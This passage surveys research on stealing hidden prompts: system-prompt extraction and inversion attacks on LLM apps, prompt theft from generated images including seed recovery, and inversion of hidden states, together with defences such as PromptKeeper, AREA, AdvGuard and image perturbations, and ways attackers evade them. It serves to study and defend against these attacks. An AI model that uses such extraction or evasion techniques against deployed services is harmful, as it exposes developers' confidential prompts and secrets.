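Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on 79 system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For the extraction attack, they used 16 queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, and averaged the results. For the inversion attack, they ran output2prompt on 64 outputs from four ordinary requests, as Zhang and colleagues had. The table gives the token F1 of the text each attack recovered.

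| Defence | Extraction: Llama | Extraction: Mistral | Inversion: Llama | Inversion: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 59.2 | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Telling the model not to disclose the prompt | 55.6 | 56.6 | 31.5 | 34.3 |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 48.8 | 52.4 | 31.9 | 33.5 |
| Replacing answers whose embedding is too close to the prompt's | 25.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
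| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 21.5 |

The last row gives the attacks' scores when there is no hidden prompt to recover. PromptKeeper removed about 99% of the extraction attack's advantage over that baseline on both models. It removed 78% of the inversion attack's advantage on Llama and 60% on Mistral.

PromptKeeper may be weaker against inversion because its examples of leaks are answers that repeat the prompt. An ordinary answer that follows the prompt without repeating it can fall closer to the "no leak" curve and pass the check. If the check flags such an answer, an honest customer who asks what the app can do gets a general chatbot's answer instead.

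The other defences barely hindered inversion, and two may have helped it. In a test with synthetic prompts on Mistral, the inverter's BLEU score was 14.5 without a defence, 19.5 when the provider rewrote suspicious queries, and 20.1 when the provider told the model not to disclose the prompt.

These results probably understate what an attacker could do. Jiang and colleagues used an inverter trained on GPT-3.5's replies to synthetic prompts and did not retrain it on answers that had passed through PromptKeeper. A retrained inverter could learn to ignore the generic replacements and use the answers that PromptKeeper did not replace.

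Averaging the results of the 16 extraction queries also obscures that an attacker needs only one success. If the test's errors are independent and α is 5%, an attacker who sends 14 queries that would each produce a leak has about an even chance of getting at least one leaking answer past the test.

### Whether the replacement is itself a signal

If the provider refused to answer whenever it detected a leak, the refusals could reveal the prompt. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on an email assistant whose hidden prompt set a limit of 100 words. The attacker told it to ignore its task and say "I draft at most 60 words", then repeated the request with other numbers between 20 and 200. The service repeated the sentence when the number was far from 100 and returned nothing when it was close, so the attacker could work out the limit.

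Regeneration removed this signal. The model with the dummy prompt repeated the sentence regardless of the number, so the attacker could not tell a close guess from a distant one.

This test covered only one prompt and one kind of query. In other cases the replacement could be easy to recognise, because the dummy prompt contains none of the app's instructions. For example, a tutoring service that normally gives hints might provide a full solution. An attacker could vary a question and note when the service starts to behave like a general chatbot, and so learn which answers the screen rejected. This signal is less clear than a refusal, but the attacker can repeat the queries.

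Writing a second answer also takes time, so when the first is rejected, its replacement may arrive late. For services that display text as the model writes it, Jiang and colleagues suggest switching to the dummy prompt partway through an answer. This avoids a restart, but the text could visibly change at that point. They did not test whether an attacker could detect the delay or the change.

### Leaks in deployed applications

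*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) reports how often deployed applications reveal their system prompts to extraction queries. The team tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including the GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and sent each query ten times. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if consistent content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers agreed that it came from the prompt.

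By this measure, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. Some unconfirmed cases could be false positives, since a model can invent similar instructions several times, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to disclose the prompt. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, and 1.6% contained secrets such as access keys. One popular travel planner had the key to a mapping service in its prompt, and the developer cancelled it after hearing from the researchers. Companies should keep such keys out of the prompt, whatever other defences they use.

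Yang and colleagues then compared defences on 50 realistic system prompts. They used 200 extraction queries for each of three models and measured usefulness with about 100 ordinary queries per prompt. A language model scored leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Llama-2 7B: leakage | Usefulness | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Usefulness | Mistral 7B: leakage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
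| Four kinds of prompt engineering | 5.4–6.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 5.3–6.4 | 6.0–7.1 |
| PromptKeeper (output detection) | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| PromptObfuscation (soft system prompt) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.3 | – | – |
| SysVec (soft system prompt) | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| AREA | 1.6 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Prompt engineering, which here means adding protective text to the system prompt, kept the applications useful but left much of the prompt exposed. The two *soft system prompt* methods, which replace the written prompt with learned vectors, leaked least but lost some of the behaviour the written prompt had specified.

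PromptKeeper did much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than in its creators' tests. Yang and colleagues attribute its low usefulness to the variety of ordinary answers, which spreads out the M values of harmless answers. More of these answers then look like leaks, and PromptKeeper replaces them with generic ones. This does not explain why it leaked so much on Llama 3.1, where Jiang and colleagues had found almost no leakage. The two studies used different prompts, queries and scores, so a provider should test PromptKeeper on its own application before relying on it.

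AREA is Yang and colleagues' own defence. They found that in successful extraction attacks, the model attended little to the instruction not to disclose the prompt and much more to the attacker's query, from the first word of the answer. AREA keeps the written prompt and adds a few learned vectors after this instruction. Training the vectors increases the model's attention to the instruction and teaches it to refuse extraction queries. Training takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor.

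AREA also withstood some attacks designed with knowledge of how it works. Queries that used long distracting text, encoded output or similar tricks had leakage scores of 1.0 to 1.3, compared with 6.1 to 7.5 without a defence. A stronger attack repeatedly revised its queries and selected the best by comparing the replies with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies had a semantic similarity of about 0.67 to the prompt, mostly because they paraphrased it. A real attacker could not make that comparison, so this result shows what the search could achieve with perfect feedback.

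AREA's training also penalises any change to the model's answers to ordinary queries. This keeps the application useful, but those answers should still give an inverter almost as much information as before.

### Looking across a series of queries

Screening queries one at a time misses many extraction attempts. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a detector for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker uses text to hijack a model's task. It detected only 38.3% of their extraction queries, many of which contain no obvious attempt at hijacking.

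A patient attacker can also spread an attack over many questions that each look harmless. In October 2026, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, described AdvGuard, a system that looks for patterns across a user's queries. It checks each query before the model sees it:

1. A small language model estimates the probability that the query is an extraction attempt. AdvGuard blocks the query if the score is above 0.8.
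2. If the query passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier query in the session, provided the two are similar enough. Rewordings of the same request gradually form a connected group.
3. Once a group has 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
4. If it is, a neural network examines how the queries connect and decides whether they look like an attack or like ordinary work, such as repeated edits to a document. If it detects an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

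AdvGuard does not use the system prompt or the model's answers. It can therefore protect a closed model, and its refusals, unlike those from output screening, cannot confirm guesses about the prompt.

In the first tests, a tenth of the queries came from four attack methods and the rest were harmless. AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones, and less than 1% in most tests.

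Even a low false alarm rate can matter on a real service, where attacks are probably much rarer. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, a 3.4% rate would produce about 34 false alarms for every attack detected.

Nayan and colleagues then placed AdvGuard inside two attacks that revise their queries after seeing the replies. PLeak searches for effective extraction queries, and LeakAgent trains a language model to write them. The table shows the range of scores, from 0 to 1, across both attacks and four models: GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. A substring match means the whole prompt appeared in the recovered text.

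| Defence | Exact match | Substring match | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73–0.95 | 0.74–0.98 | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions before and after the query | 0.22–0.93 | 0.37–0.95 | 0.64–0.99 |
| Deleting leaked text from answers | 0.00–0.19 | 0.09–0.33 | 0.33–0.63 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.02–0.25 |

AdvGuard and PromptKeeper both prevented nearly all exact recovery. AdvGuard did worst against LeakAgent on Qwen 2.5, where the recovered text scored 0.52 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.34 under PromptKeeper. A provider that can use either might therefore get slightly better protection from PromptKeeper, but risks losing useful answers. Deleting leaked text removed most exact copies but left much of the meaning.

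PLeak and LeakAgent adapt to the replies they receive, but neither was designed to evade AdvGuard. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could spread the queries over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model, and they acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection.

### Inversion from harmless queries

Only one of these three screening studies, by Jiang and colleagues, reports a test against inversion from ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues exclude such attacks to focus on extraction. Nayan and colleagues use four attack methods in their main tests, none of which is an inverter that reads ordinary answers.

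AdvGuard would probably not detect a prompt inversion attack. It looks for a pattern only after 30 related queries, while Output2prompt can work from four requests and Inv2A from eight. Any new customer might also send the same requests, such as asking an app to describe itself or suggest example questions. An attacker can also invert a reply that somebody else has posted online, without sending the service any queries.

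## Generated images and the perturbations meant to protect their prompts

Sellers of image prompts show sample pictures to buyers, and thieves can study the same pictures without sending a query. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the top 50 sellers on PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, earned about $186,500 from 45,000 prompts in nine months. A chatbot's provider can screen or withhold a suspicious answer, but a seller cannot do the same with sample pictures and can only alter them.

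### Captioning the subject and detecting the style

Image prompts usually describe the subject briefly and then list *modifiers*, which are words or phrases that set the style, such as "highly detailed", "concept art" or an artist's name. Shen and colleagues collected 61,467 prompts and their pictures from Lexica, a gallery of images made with the open model Stable Diffusion. The average prompt had 11 modifiers, and the subject took up less than a quarter of the text. The prompts contained 77,616 different modifiers, but only 7,672 appeared more than ten times, so an attacker can cover most of what people write with a fairly short list.

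An ordinary captioning model, which describes a picture in a sentence, would report a treasure chest and miss the style in which the artist wanted it drawn. PromptStealer, the attack that Shen and colleagues built, therefore uses two models, both trained further on the Lexica pictures:

1. A captioning model called BLIP writes the subject.
2. A classifier gives each of the 7,672 modifiers a score between 0 and 1, according to how likely it is that the prompt contained it.
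3. The attack keeps every modifier that scores above 0.6 and adds it to the subject.

The researchers scored the modifiers by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of modifiers that two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. PromptStealer averaged 0.43. A recovered prompt would get that score if it had 9 modifiers and 6 of them matched the original's 11, since 6 / (11 + 9 − 6) ≈ 0.43.

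| Attack | Prompt similarity | Modifier similarity | Image similarity | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning model | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Captioning model trained on Lexica | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| PromptStealer | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |

Prompt similarity and image similarity are cosine similarities between embeddings. For image similarity and the human rating, the researchers generated new pictures from the recovered prompt and compared them with the original. The human ratings cover only ten pictures for each attack, with two people rating each one. Image similarity is high even for an ordinary caption, which scores 0.65.

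PromptStealer's worst mistakes were in identifying the subject. It described a named character as "a young man" and mistook a Havanese dog for a Maltese terrier. An attacker can correct such errors by looking at the picture, which matters when designing defences.

The attack did less well on ten prompts from real marketplaces. Modifier similarity fell to 0.22, but the human rating was still 4.05, so the recovered prompts produced similar pictures with largely different modifiers. In a few trials on pictures from Midjourney and DALL·E 2, which the classifier was not trained on, the attack found some of the modifiers but could not reliably identify the artists. Having several pictures from the same prompt helps the attacker. Combining the modifiers found in each picture raised prompt similarity on the Lexica test from 0.70 to 0.77.

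### Searching with an image-text encoder

Other attacks search for a prompt that fits the picture. Many use CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on captioned images to map pictures and text into the same embedding space. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a phrase and a picture indicates how well they match.

CLIP Interrogator, a free tool, starts with a caption and keeps adding modifiers as long as they make the text more similar to the image. It needs no collection of stolen prompts, but it often picks phrases that fit the picture and were not in the original prompt. For one portrait it added "looks like alison brie", and several of the regenerated pictures resembled that actress.

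Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed a more careful search called Prometheus:

1. BLIP writes 400 varied captions of the picture. A grammar tool takes out the noun phrases and phrases of place or time, such as "during a sunset", and adds them to a fixed list of style words. This raised the share of the original modifiers that the candidates covered from 78% to 96%.
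2. CLIP ranks each candidate by how much it improves the current prompt.
3. An image generator on the attacker's own computer draws a picture from the prompt with the next candidate added. If the new picture is closer to the original by a set margin, the candidate stays.
4. The attack repeats the third step up to 200 times.

The ranking in the second step uses the formula

gain(m) = cos(T(p + m), I(s)) − cos(T(p), I(s))

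where p is the current prompt, m the candidate, s the picture on sale, and T and I are CLIP's text and image encoders. Suppose "two mice on a stage" has a similarity of 0.24 with the picture, and adding "sculpture" raises it to 0.27. The gain is 0.03. Scoring "sculpture" by itself would ignore what the rest of the prompt already describes.

Prometheus takes about two minutes per prompt and can use any open generator, even if the seller used a closed one. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 24 pictures generated from prompts on sale at two marketplaces. They counted an attempt as successful if the embeddings of the recovered and original prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.8. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the local generator, Prometheus succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 37.5% for PromptStealer and 33.3% for a description by GPT-4o. The difference almost disappeared in a test that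 merged the prompts recovered from several pictures in one style, where Prometheus scored 79% and PromptStealer 75%. Even the older PromptStealer is therefore effective when a seller posts a whole set of samples.

Trained inverters also work on images. Ye, Zhu and colleagues, whose text inverter attacked GPT-4, apply the same approach to generated pictures.

### Checking each detail against the picture

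Captioning models sometimes invent details. *PROVE*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that checks each detail before using it, with no training and no image generator:

1. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, writes a caption and lists every visible object.
2. An object detector draws a box around each object, and the vision-language model describes what is in the box.
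3. A program splits each description into short claims, and CLIP checks every claim against the contents of the box.
4. The program works out the number of objects and their positions from the boxes, because CLIP is poor at counting and at spatial order.
5. Fixed rules join the surviving claims into a prompt.

The check in the third step keeps a claim c about an object if

cos(box, c) ≥ cos(box, label) − 0.03

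where the label is just the object's name. If "nightstand" has a similarity of 0.26 with the box, "dark wooden nightstand" stays at 0.24 and "nightstand with a vase" goes at 0.21. The rule allows a small drop because CLIP's similarity tends to fall as a description becomes more specific, even when it is correct.

The researchers used 100 images from each of three collections. Two of these contain ordinary photographs, so only the Lexica pictures had a hidden prompt to recover. The recovered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.49 with the originals, barely above the 0.47 the researchers got by asking a vision-language model to describe the picture. With the generator FLUX.1, the new attack reproduced the picture better than the description did, with an image similarity of 0.74 against 0.62. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the description did slightly better, at 0.63 against 0.61.

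The attack is designed never to name an artist or a platform. Artists' names are among the most influential modifiers, so the attack is more useful for making a similar picture than for reselling the prompt.

### What the random seed adds

The software generates a diffusion model's starting noise from a number called the *seed*. The same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture, while a new seed gives a different picture of the same thing. This is a problem for any attack that tests a candidate prompt by generating a picture from it, because the right prompt with the wrong seed can produce a picture less like the original than a wrong prompt with the right seed does.

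*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 1,000 prompts using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. Changing one modifier and keeping the seed gave a median difference of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for keeping the prompt and changing the seed.

An attacker needs the exact seed, because a rough guess at the starting noise does not help much. Two unrelated noise patterns, each with a variance of 1, have a mean squared difference of 2. Mächtle and colleagues found that the difference between the guess and the true noise has to fall to about 0.1 before the modifiers matter more than the seed. Their best attempt to calculate the noise from the finished picture reached 1.00, the same as a guess of all zeros.

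Their tool, SeedSnitch, finds the seed by trial and error. It converts the picture into a *latent*, the smaller grid of numbers that the model works on. It then generates the starting noise for every possible seed and picks the seed whose noise is closest to the latent. This works because a trace of the starting noise survives all the denoising steps, and the search doesn't require the prompt.

The search is practical because much of the software allows few seeds. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks one of 100,000, and SeedSnitch found the right seed for all 1,000 test pictures, in about 85 seconds each. Several popular programs use PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to generate random numbers on the computer's main processor. The generator uses only the last 32 bits of the seed, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities.

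Mächtle and colleagues report that they can recover about 95% of seeds on CivitAI, a site where people share generated pictures, in 140 minutes each. Those two numbers come from separate tests:

- For the 95%, they took 895 pictures whose seeds the users had published. SeedSnitch had to pick the true seed from a pool that also held 100,000 random ones.
- For the 140 minutes, they searched all 4.3 billion seeds for 50 pictures and found the right one every time. They had chosen pictures that they already knew came from the weak generator.

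A wrong seed has far more chances to fit by accident in a full search than in a pool of 100,000. The perfect result on 50 pictures suggests this rarely happens, but nobody has confirmed the 95% figure with full searches. Mächtle and colleagues think most of the failures were pictures that users had edited afterwards or made with a different random number generator.

Once it has the seed, their attack, PromptPirate, searches for the modifiers with a genetic algorithm. It generates images from 150 candidate lists, keeps and recombines the best lists, and repeats this 25 times, which takes about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. When the researchers supplied the subject, PromptPirate's images looked more like the originals than PromptStealer's, with a perceptual similarity of 0.52 against 0.47. However, PromptStealer recovered text closer to the original prompt, scoring 0.77 against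 0.71.

The countermeasure is to generate the noise with a cryptographic algorithm such as ChaCha20 and a 256-bit seed. Generating the noise then takes about eight times as long, but this step is less than 0.04% of the time needed to make a picture. The longer seed protects the prompt by making the search too large. At SeedSnitch's speed, searching for even a 64-bit seed would take more than a million years. The software has to choose the seed at random, though, because an attacker can guess small numbers like those some CivitAI users had apparently typed in themselves, however long the seed is allowed to be. Pictures that are already online also remain exposed.

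Mächtle and colleagues argue that this countermeasure defeats both prompt stealing by optimisation and seed stealing. Their results support the claim about seed stealing much better than the claim about prompt stealing. When they gave PromptPirate a wrong seed for 50 prompts, its scores fell by only 5% on average. PromptStealer, Prometheus and the attack in *PROVE* never use the seed. Longer seeds are an easy improvement for sellers, but they do very little to protect the prompt itself.

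### How a protective perturbation works

A more direct defence changes the picture so that the attacker's software misreads it while people see no difference. Let x be the picture's colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, f the encoder that the defender wants to mislead, and δ the change. The defender looks for the δ that solves

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

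A common limit on the perturbation is ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *PROVE* describes this as the standard bound, at which people cannot see the change in natural images. The change may be easier to notice in the flat areas of an illustration.

The defender finds the change in small steps:

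1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the similarity would change if each colour value rose slightly.
2. Move every value a small distance in the direction that lowers the similarity.
3. If a value is now more than ε from where it started, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat, typically 100 or 200 times.

Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has n = 786,432 colour values. Suppose for simplicity that each value affects the encoder's output equally, by g per unit of change. If every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the effects add up to ε · n · g. If the values move up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the total is about ε · √n · g. The chosen perturbation therefore has √n times the effect of random noise of the same size, or nearly 900 times.

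The harmful directions come from one encoder's gradients, but the defender cannot know which encoder a thief will use. If another encoder responds to the same pixels in unrelated ways, the perturbation affects it no more than random noise would. Real encoders often have something in common, so the effect on a second one can fall anywhere between that of random noise and the full effect on the first.

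### PromptShield and the attacker's own model

PromptShield, which Shen and colleagues proposed together with PromptStealer, is a perturbation of this kind. They designed it to target the classifier that detects modifiers rather than the captioning model, because an attacker can see and fix a wrong subject, whereas a missing artist in a long list of modifiers is hard to notice.

The defence takes the true prompt, removes the artists' names from its list of modifiers, then adjusts the picture over 100 steps until the classifier's output matches the shortened list. The limit on the change, ε, was 0.2, about six times the usual 8/255 if the colour values run from 0 to 1. The average squared change was only 0.0007, or a typical shift of about 7 levels out of 255 on that scale.

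The paper's appendix compares the results with those of an adaptive attack, in which the researchers trained the classifier on shielded pictures and their true modifiers.

| Picture and attack | Prompt similarity | Modifier similarity | Image similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, ordinary attack | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |
| Shielded, ordinary attack | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.85 |
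| Shielded, retrained attack | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 4.05 |

PromptShield worked as intended against the ordinary attack. It lowered the similarity score for artists' names from 0.49 to 0.06, and people who compared the pictures thought the copies looked much less like the originals.

However, the score for all modifiers together rose from 0.43 to 0.74. Shen and colleagues suggest that without the artists the classifier has more capacity for the other modifiers. A simpler explanation is that the defence optimised the picture to make the classifier output exactly those modifiers, since its target was the true list without the artists. In that case, the perturbation helped the thief recover the rest of the prompt more accurately. This version would not protect a prompt that contains no artists' names, and might make it easier to steal.

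Retraining restored most of the attack's effectiveness. The human rating recovered 2.20 of the 2.60 points it had lost, and prompt similarity ended slightly above its level for unprotected pictures. Image similarity recovered only 0.02 of the 0.09 it had lost, so the measures disagree about how much protection was left. It is difficult to say which is more accurate because the human ratings come from a small sample. An attacker could produce the training data by applying the protection to public pictures from Lexica, where the prompts are already known.

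PromptShield also requires the defender to have the attacker's model, including its internal values, which Shen and colleagues call a strong assumption and the main weakness of their defence. A version they built for CLIP Interrogator worked against that tool, lowering image similarity from 0.77 to 0.51. But when they tested that version's perturbations against PromptStealer, they described the results as "not promising" and gave no figures.

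A second way of calculating the perturbation, known as C&W after Carlini and Wagner, lowered the overall modifier similarity to 0.21 and the human rating to 2.50. The average squared change was 0.08, over a hundred times larger than with the first method. The paper describes this change as invisible too, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it would be a typical shift of about 72 levels out of 255, which anybody would see. Either the figure uses a different scale or the perturbation that better protected the modifiers also visibly damaged the picture.

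### Switching to another captioning model

Zhao and colleagues did not test PromptShield because it does not apply to Prometheus. PromptShield misleads a classifier that predicts prompt modifiers, and it requires full access to that exact classifier. Prometheus has no such classifier; it gets its modifiers from captions and a word list, and tests them by generating images.

They designed their own defence instead, called PromptGuard, which targets the models that Prometheus does use. It looks for a protected picture ŝ that solves

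minimise 0.5 · cos(B(s), B(ŝ)) + 0.5 · cos(C(s), C(ŝ)), with every colour value within 8/255 of the original

where s is the original picture, B is the captioning model and C is the model that matches modifiers to the picture. The search takes 200 steps. They compared it with random noise of the same size, a puzzle effect laid over the picture, and repeated text marking who owns the picture. Sellers already use the last two on PromptBase.

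| Protection | Successful attempts | Average prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.799 |
| Random noise | 58.3% | 0.795 |
| Puzzle effect | 61.1% | 0.799 |
| Text watermark | 41.7% | 0.788 |
| PromptGuard | 27.8% | 0.774 |
| PromptGuard, attacker uses another captioning model | 67.9% | 0.804 |

In the first five rows, the attacker did not try to get around the protection. PromptGuard more than halved the success rate, while random noise of the same size barely changed it, as expected from the calculation of how effects add and cancel.

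The success rate makes PromptGuard look stronger than it was, though. An attempt counted as successful if its similarity was above 0.8, and the average without any defence was 0.799, so a slight drop was enough to push many attempts below that threshold. With PromptGuard, the average fell by only 0.025, so most of the recovered prompts were probably still nearly as close in meaning to the originals.

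The last row shows the adaptive test. The defender had calculated the perturbation using one version of BLIP, and the attacker switched to a larger version with a different image encoder. The success rate rose to 67.9%, above the rate for unprotected pictures. The attacker did not have to study the perturbation, retrain anything or clean the picture. One might have expected the perturbation to carry over better to another version of BLIP than to an unrelated model.

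The increase above 62.5% probably means little, because it amounts to about one picture in 24 and the larger captioning model may just be better. Zhao and colleagues do not report how that model performed on unprotected pictures. PromptGuard might therefore still have had some effect on it, but too little to help a seller.

### Noise, puzzles and watermarks on other images

*PROVE* reports similar tests with a different attack. One defence adds random noise to the picture, another cuts it into a grid of 16 pieces and shifts each one, and a third lays semi-transparent text across it. The fourth, *adversarial CLIP*, perturbs the picture over 100 steps, within the 8/255 limit, to mislead the CLIP encoder. The table gives the results for Lexica prompts with the FLUX.1 generator.

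| Protection | Image similarity | Prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.470 |
| Random noise | 0.708 | 0.447 |
| Puzzle | 0.712 | 0.453 |
| Text watermark | 0.657 | 0.446 |
| Adversarial CLIP | 0.720 | 0.454 |

In each of these four tests, the researchers ran the same attack on protected and unprotected pictures, without adapting it to the protection by retraining it or changing any of its models. The protection had little effect, and an attacker who adapted to it would do at least as well.

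The adversarial CLIP perturbation failed because CLIP has a minor role in this attack. The captions, the list of objects and the boxes come from other models, which the perturbation did not target. When CLIP wrongly rejects a claim, the attack uses only the object's name, so "dark wooden nightstand" becomes "nightstand". The prompt gets vaguer but still describes the right picture. An attack that uses CLIP for its whole search, as CLIP Interrogator does, has no such fallback. This fits the large drop Shen and colleagues measured when they perturbed pictures to protect them against CLIP Interrogator.

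This result does not show that every perturbation within 8/255 would fail. The researchers did not test perturbations that target the vision-language model writing the captions. If a defender used one, the attacker could replace that model with one of the many others available, as Zhao and colleagues replaced BLIP.

The visible watermark lowered image similarity by 11%, more than the other three did. It was also the most effective of the ordinary protections against Prometheus. PromptBase introduced a watermark editor for its sellers after Shen and colleagues reported their attack. But even with the watermark, the recovered prompts reproduced the pictures better than a simple description of the unprotected pictures did (0.66 against 0.62). A watermark also spoils the sample meant to attract buyers. An attacker might regain some of the lost similarity by erasing the watermark's text with an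 image editor or deleting any mention of it from the recovered prompt, but neither study tested this.

### Evidence from tools that protect artists

Artists use the same kind of perturbation to prevent imitation of their style, rather than to hide a prompt. Glaze, the best-known tool, makes small changes to an artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. Zhao and colleagues considered testing Glaze against Prometheus but could not, because Glaze's code is not public.

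Attackers have had more time to work on these tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple processing with existing software, such as upscaling a picture, greatly weakened Glaze and two similar tools. The Glaze team replied with an updated version intended to resist the attack. Foerster and colleagues then presented *LightShed* (2025), a method that learns to recognise and remove such perturbations.

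These studies measured how well a generator could imitate a style, so they don't establish how much of a prompt an attacker could recover. But they suggest an attack that takes less work than retraining a classifier, which is to clean a shielded picture before captioning it. PromptShield and PromptGuard have no published results against upscaling or any other cleaning method. The exchange over Glaze also shows a disadvantage that prompt sellers share with artists. A new version of the defence protects only pictures published afterwards, while a thief who saved an old sample can try every new attack on it.

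## Noise on hidden states and embeddings

The sender can add only limited noise to a hidden state. Unlike an altered picture, which only has to look right, the noisy state has to be accurate enough for another computer to continue the model's calculation from it.

### Who receives internal vectors

In *split inference*, a phone and a cloud server each run some of a model's layers, and the server receives one hidden state for every token of the prompt. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes another recipient, an outside auditor who reads a model's hidden states to detect factual errors or attempts to get around its safety training. A service that returns enough logprobs also reveals a hidden state indirectly.

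A company that wants to search its documents by meaning converts each passage into a single vector, called an embedding, and stores the embeddings in a database that another firm may run. That firm, or anyone who breaks into the database, can read the embeddings even if the text is kept elsewhere.

Hidden states expose far more data than embeddings. Sending a server the Llama-2 7B hidden states for a 100-token prompt exposes 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 410,000 numbers. A typical embedding represents a whole passage with 768 numbers. Unless the sender encrypts the vectors or obfuscates the model's weights, the recipient can try to recover the text from either.

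### Searching for an input that fits

A server that has the model's weights can run the layers that run on the phone, using inputs it chooses, and compare the results with the hidden states it received. It cannot try every possible prompt, so it searches among *token embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change gradually.

The simplest version is ActInv, which Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, describe. It works as follows:

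1. It fills every position of the unknown prompt with a randomly chosen token embedding.
2. It runs the phone's layers on these embeddings and measures how far the results are from the intercepted hidden states.
3. It calculates which changes to the embeddings would reduce that distance, and adjusts all positions together. It does this 2,000 times.
4. It replaces each adjusted embedding with the nearest one in the model's vocabulary, which gives a token.

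Fan and Wang tested ActInv on ten models with up to 30 billion parameters, using general questions and patients' messages to doctors. The phone ran the first five blocks of layers. ActInv recovered at least 92% of the original tokens on every model, and over 98% on each Qwen3 model.

An earlier attack by Qu and colleagues (2025) uses *constrained optimisation*, keeping its trial embeddings close to the distribution of real ones. Without this constraint, the search can find vectors that reproduce the hidden states but are unlike any real token's embedding. The attack then chooses the tokens by checking them against the hidden states and using another language model to estimate which words are plausible.

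Searching is harder when the hidden states come from a deep layer. The attack has to trace the effect of each change back through many layers, and the gradients that guide the search can become enormous. Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around 10¹² at the eighth layer. Their solution, *Token Basis Selection*, builds every trial embedding from a fixed set of about 4,000 vectors and limits how much of each it can use. It has about 30 times fewer values to adjust than an older method, which gave a separate score to every token in a vocabulary of over 120,000.

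Fan and Wang compared these attacks on Qwen3-8B, along with a classifier by Luo and colleagues (2025) that learns to predict each token from its hidden state. The scores are averages of precision and recall.

| Attack | No defence | Half the numbers set to zero | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Luo and colleagues) | 43% | 19% | 0.2 minutes, after training |
| Token Basis Selection | 88% | 82% | 7.4 minutes |
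| Constrained optimisation (Qu and colleagues) | 98% | 96% | 9.6 minutes |
| ActInv | 99.5% | 97% | 7.2 minutes |

The defence in the third column, *sparsification*, removes the numbers closest to zero. It works only when it removes a large share of the numbers. On the smallest Qwen3 model, ActInv's precision on general questions fell to 93% when the phone removed 50% of them, to 70% when it removed 70%, and to 28% when it removed 90%.

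Running more layers on the phone gives some protection. Dong and colleagues attacked Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, with prompts of up to 63 tokens. They recovered 53% of the prompts exactly from layer 2, 32% from layer 16 and 4% from the last layer, where the token F1 was still 56. The attack also worked on long prompts. From the middle layer of Llama-3 8B, it reconstructed a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 87, although it recovered none of the long test prompts word for word.

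### Training a generator

An auditor may see hidden states without having the weights. Dong and colleagues assume that an attacker in this position can still send texts to the model and record the resulting states. The attacker first checks whether these states resemble those of a known open model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the hidden states stay close to those of the original. If there is a match, the attacker can run the search on the open model instead.

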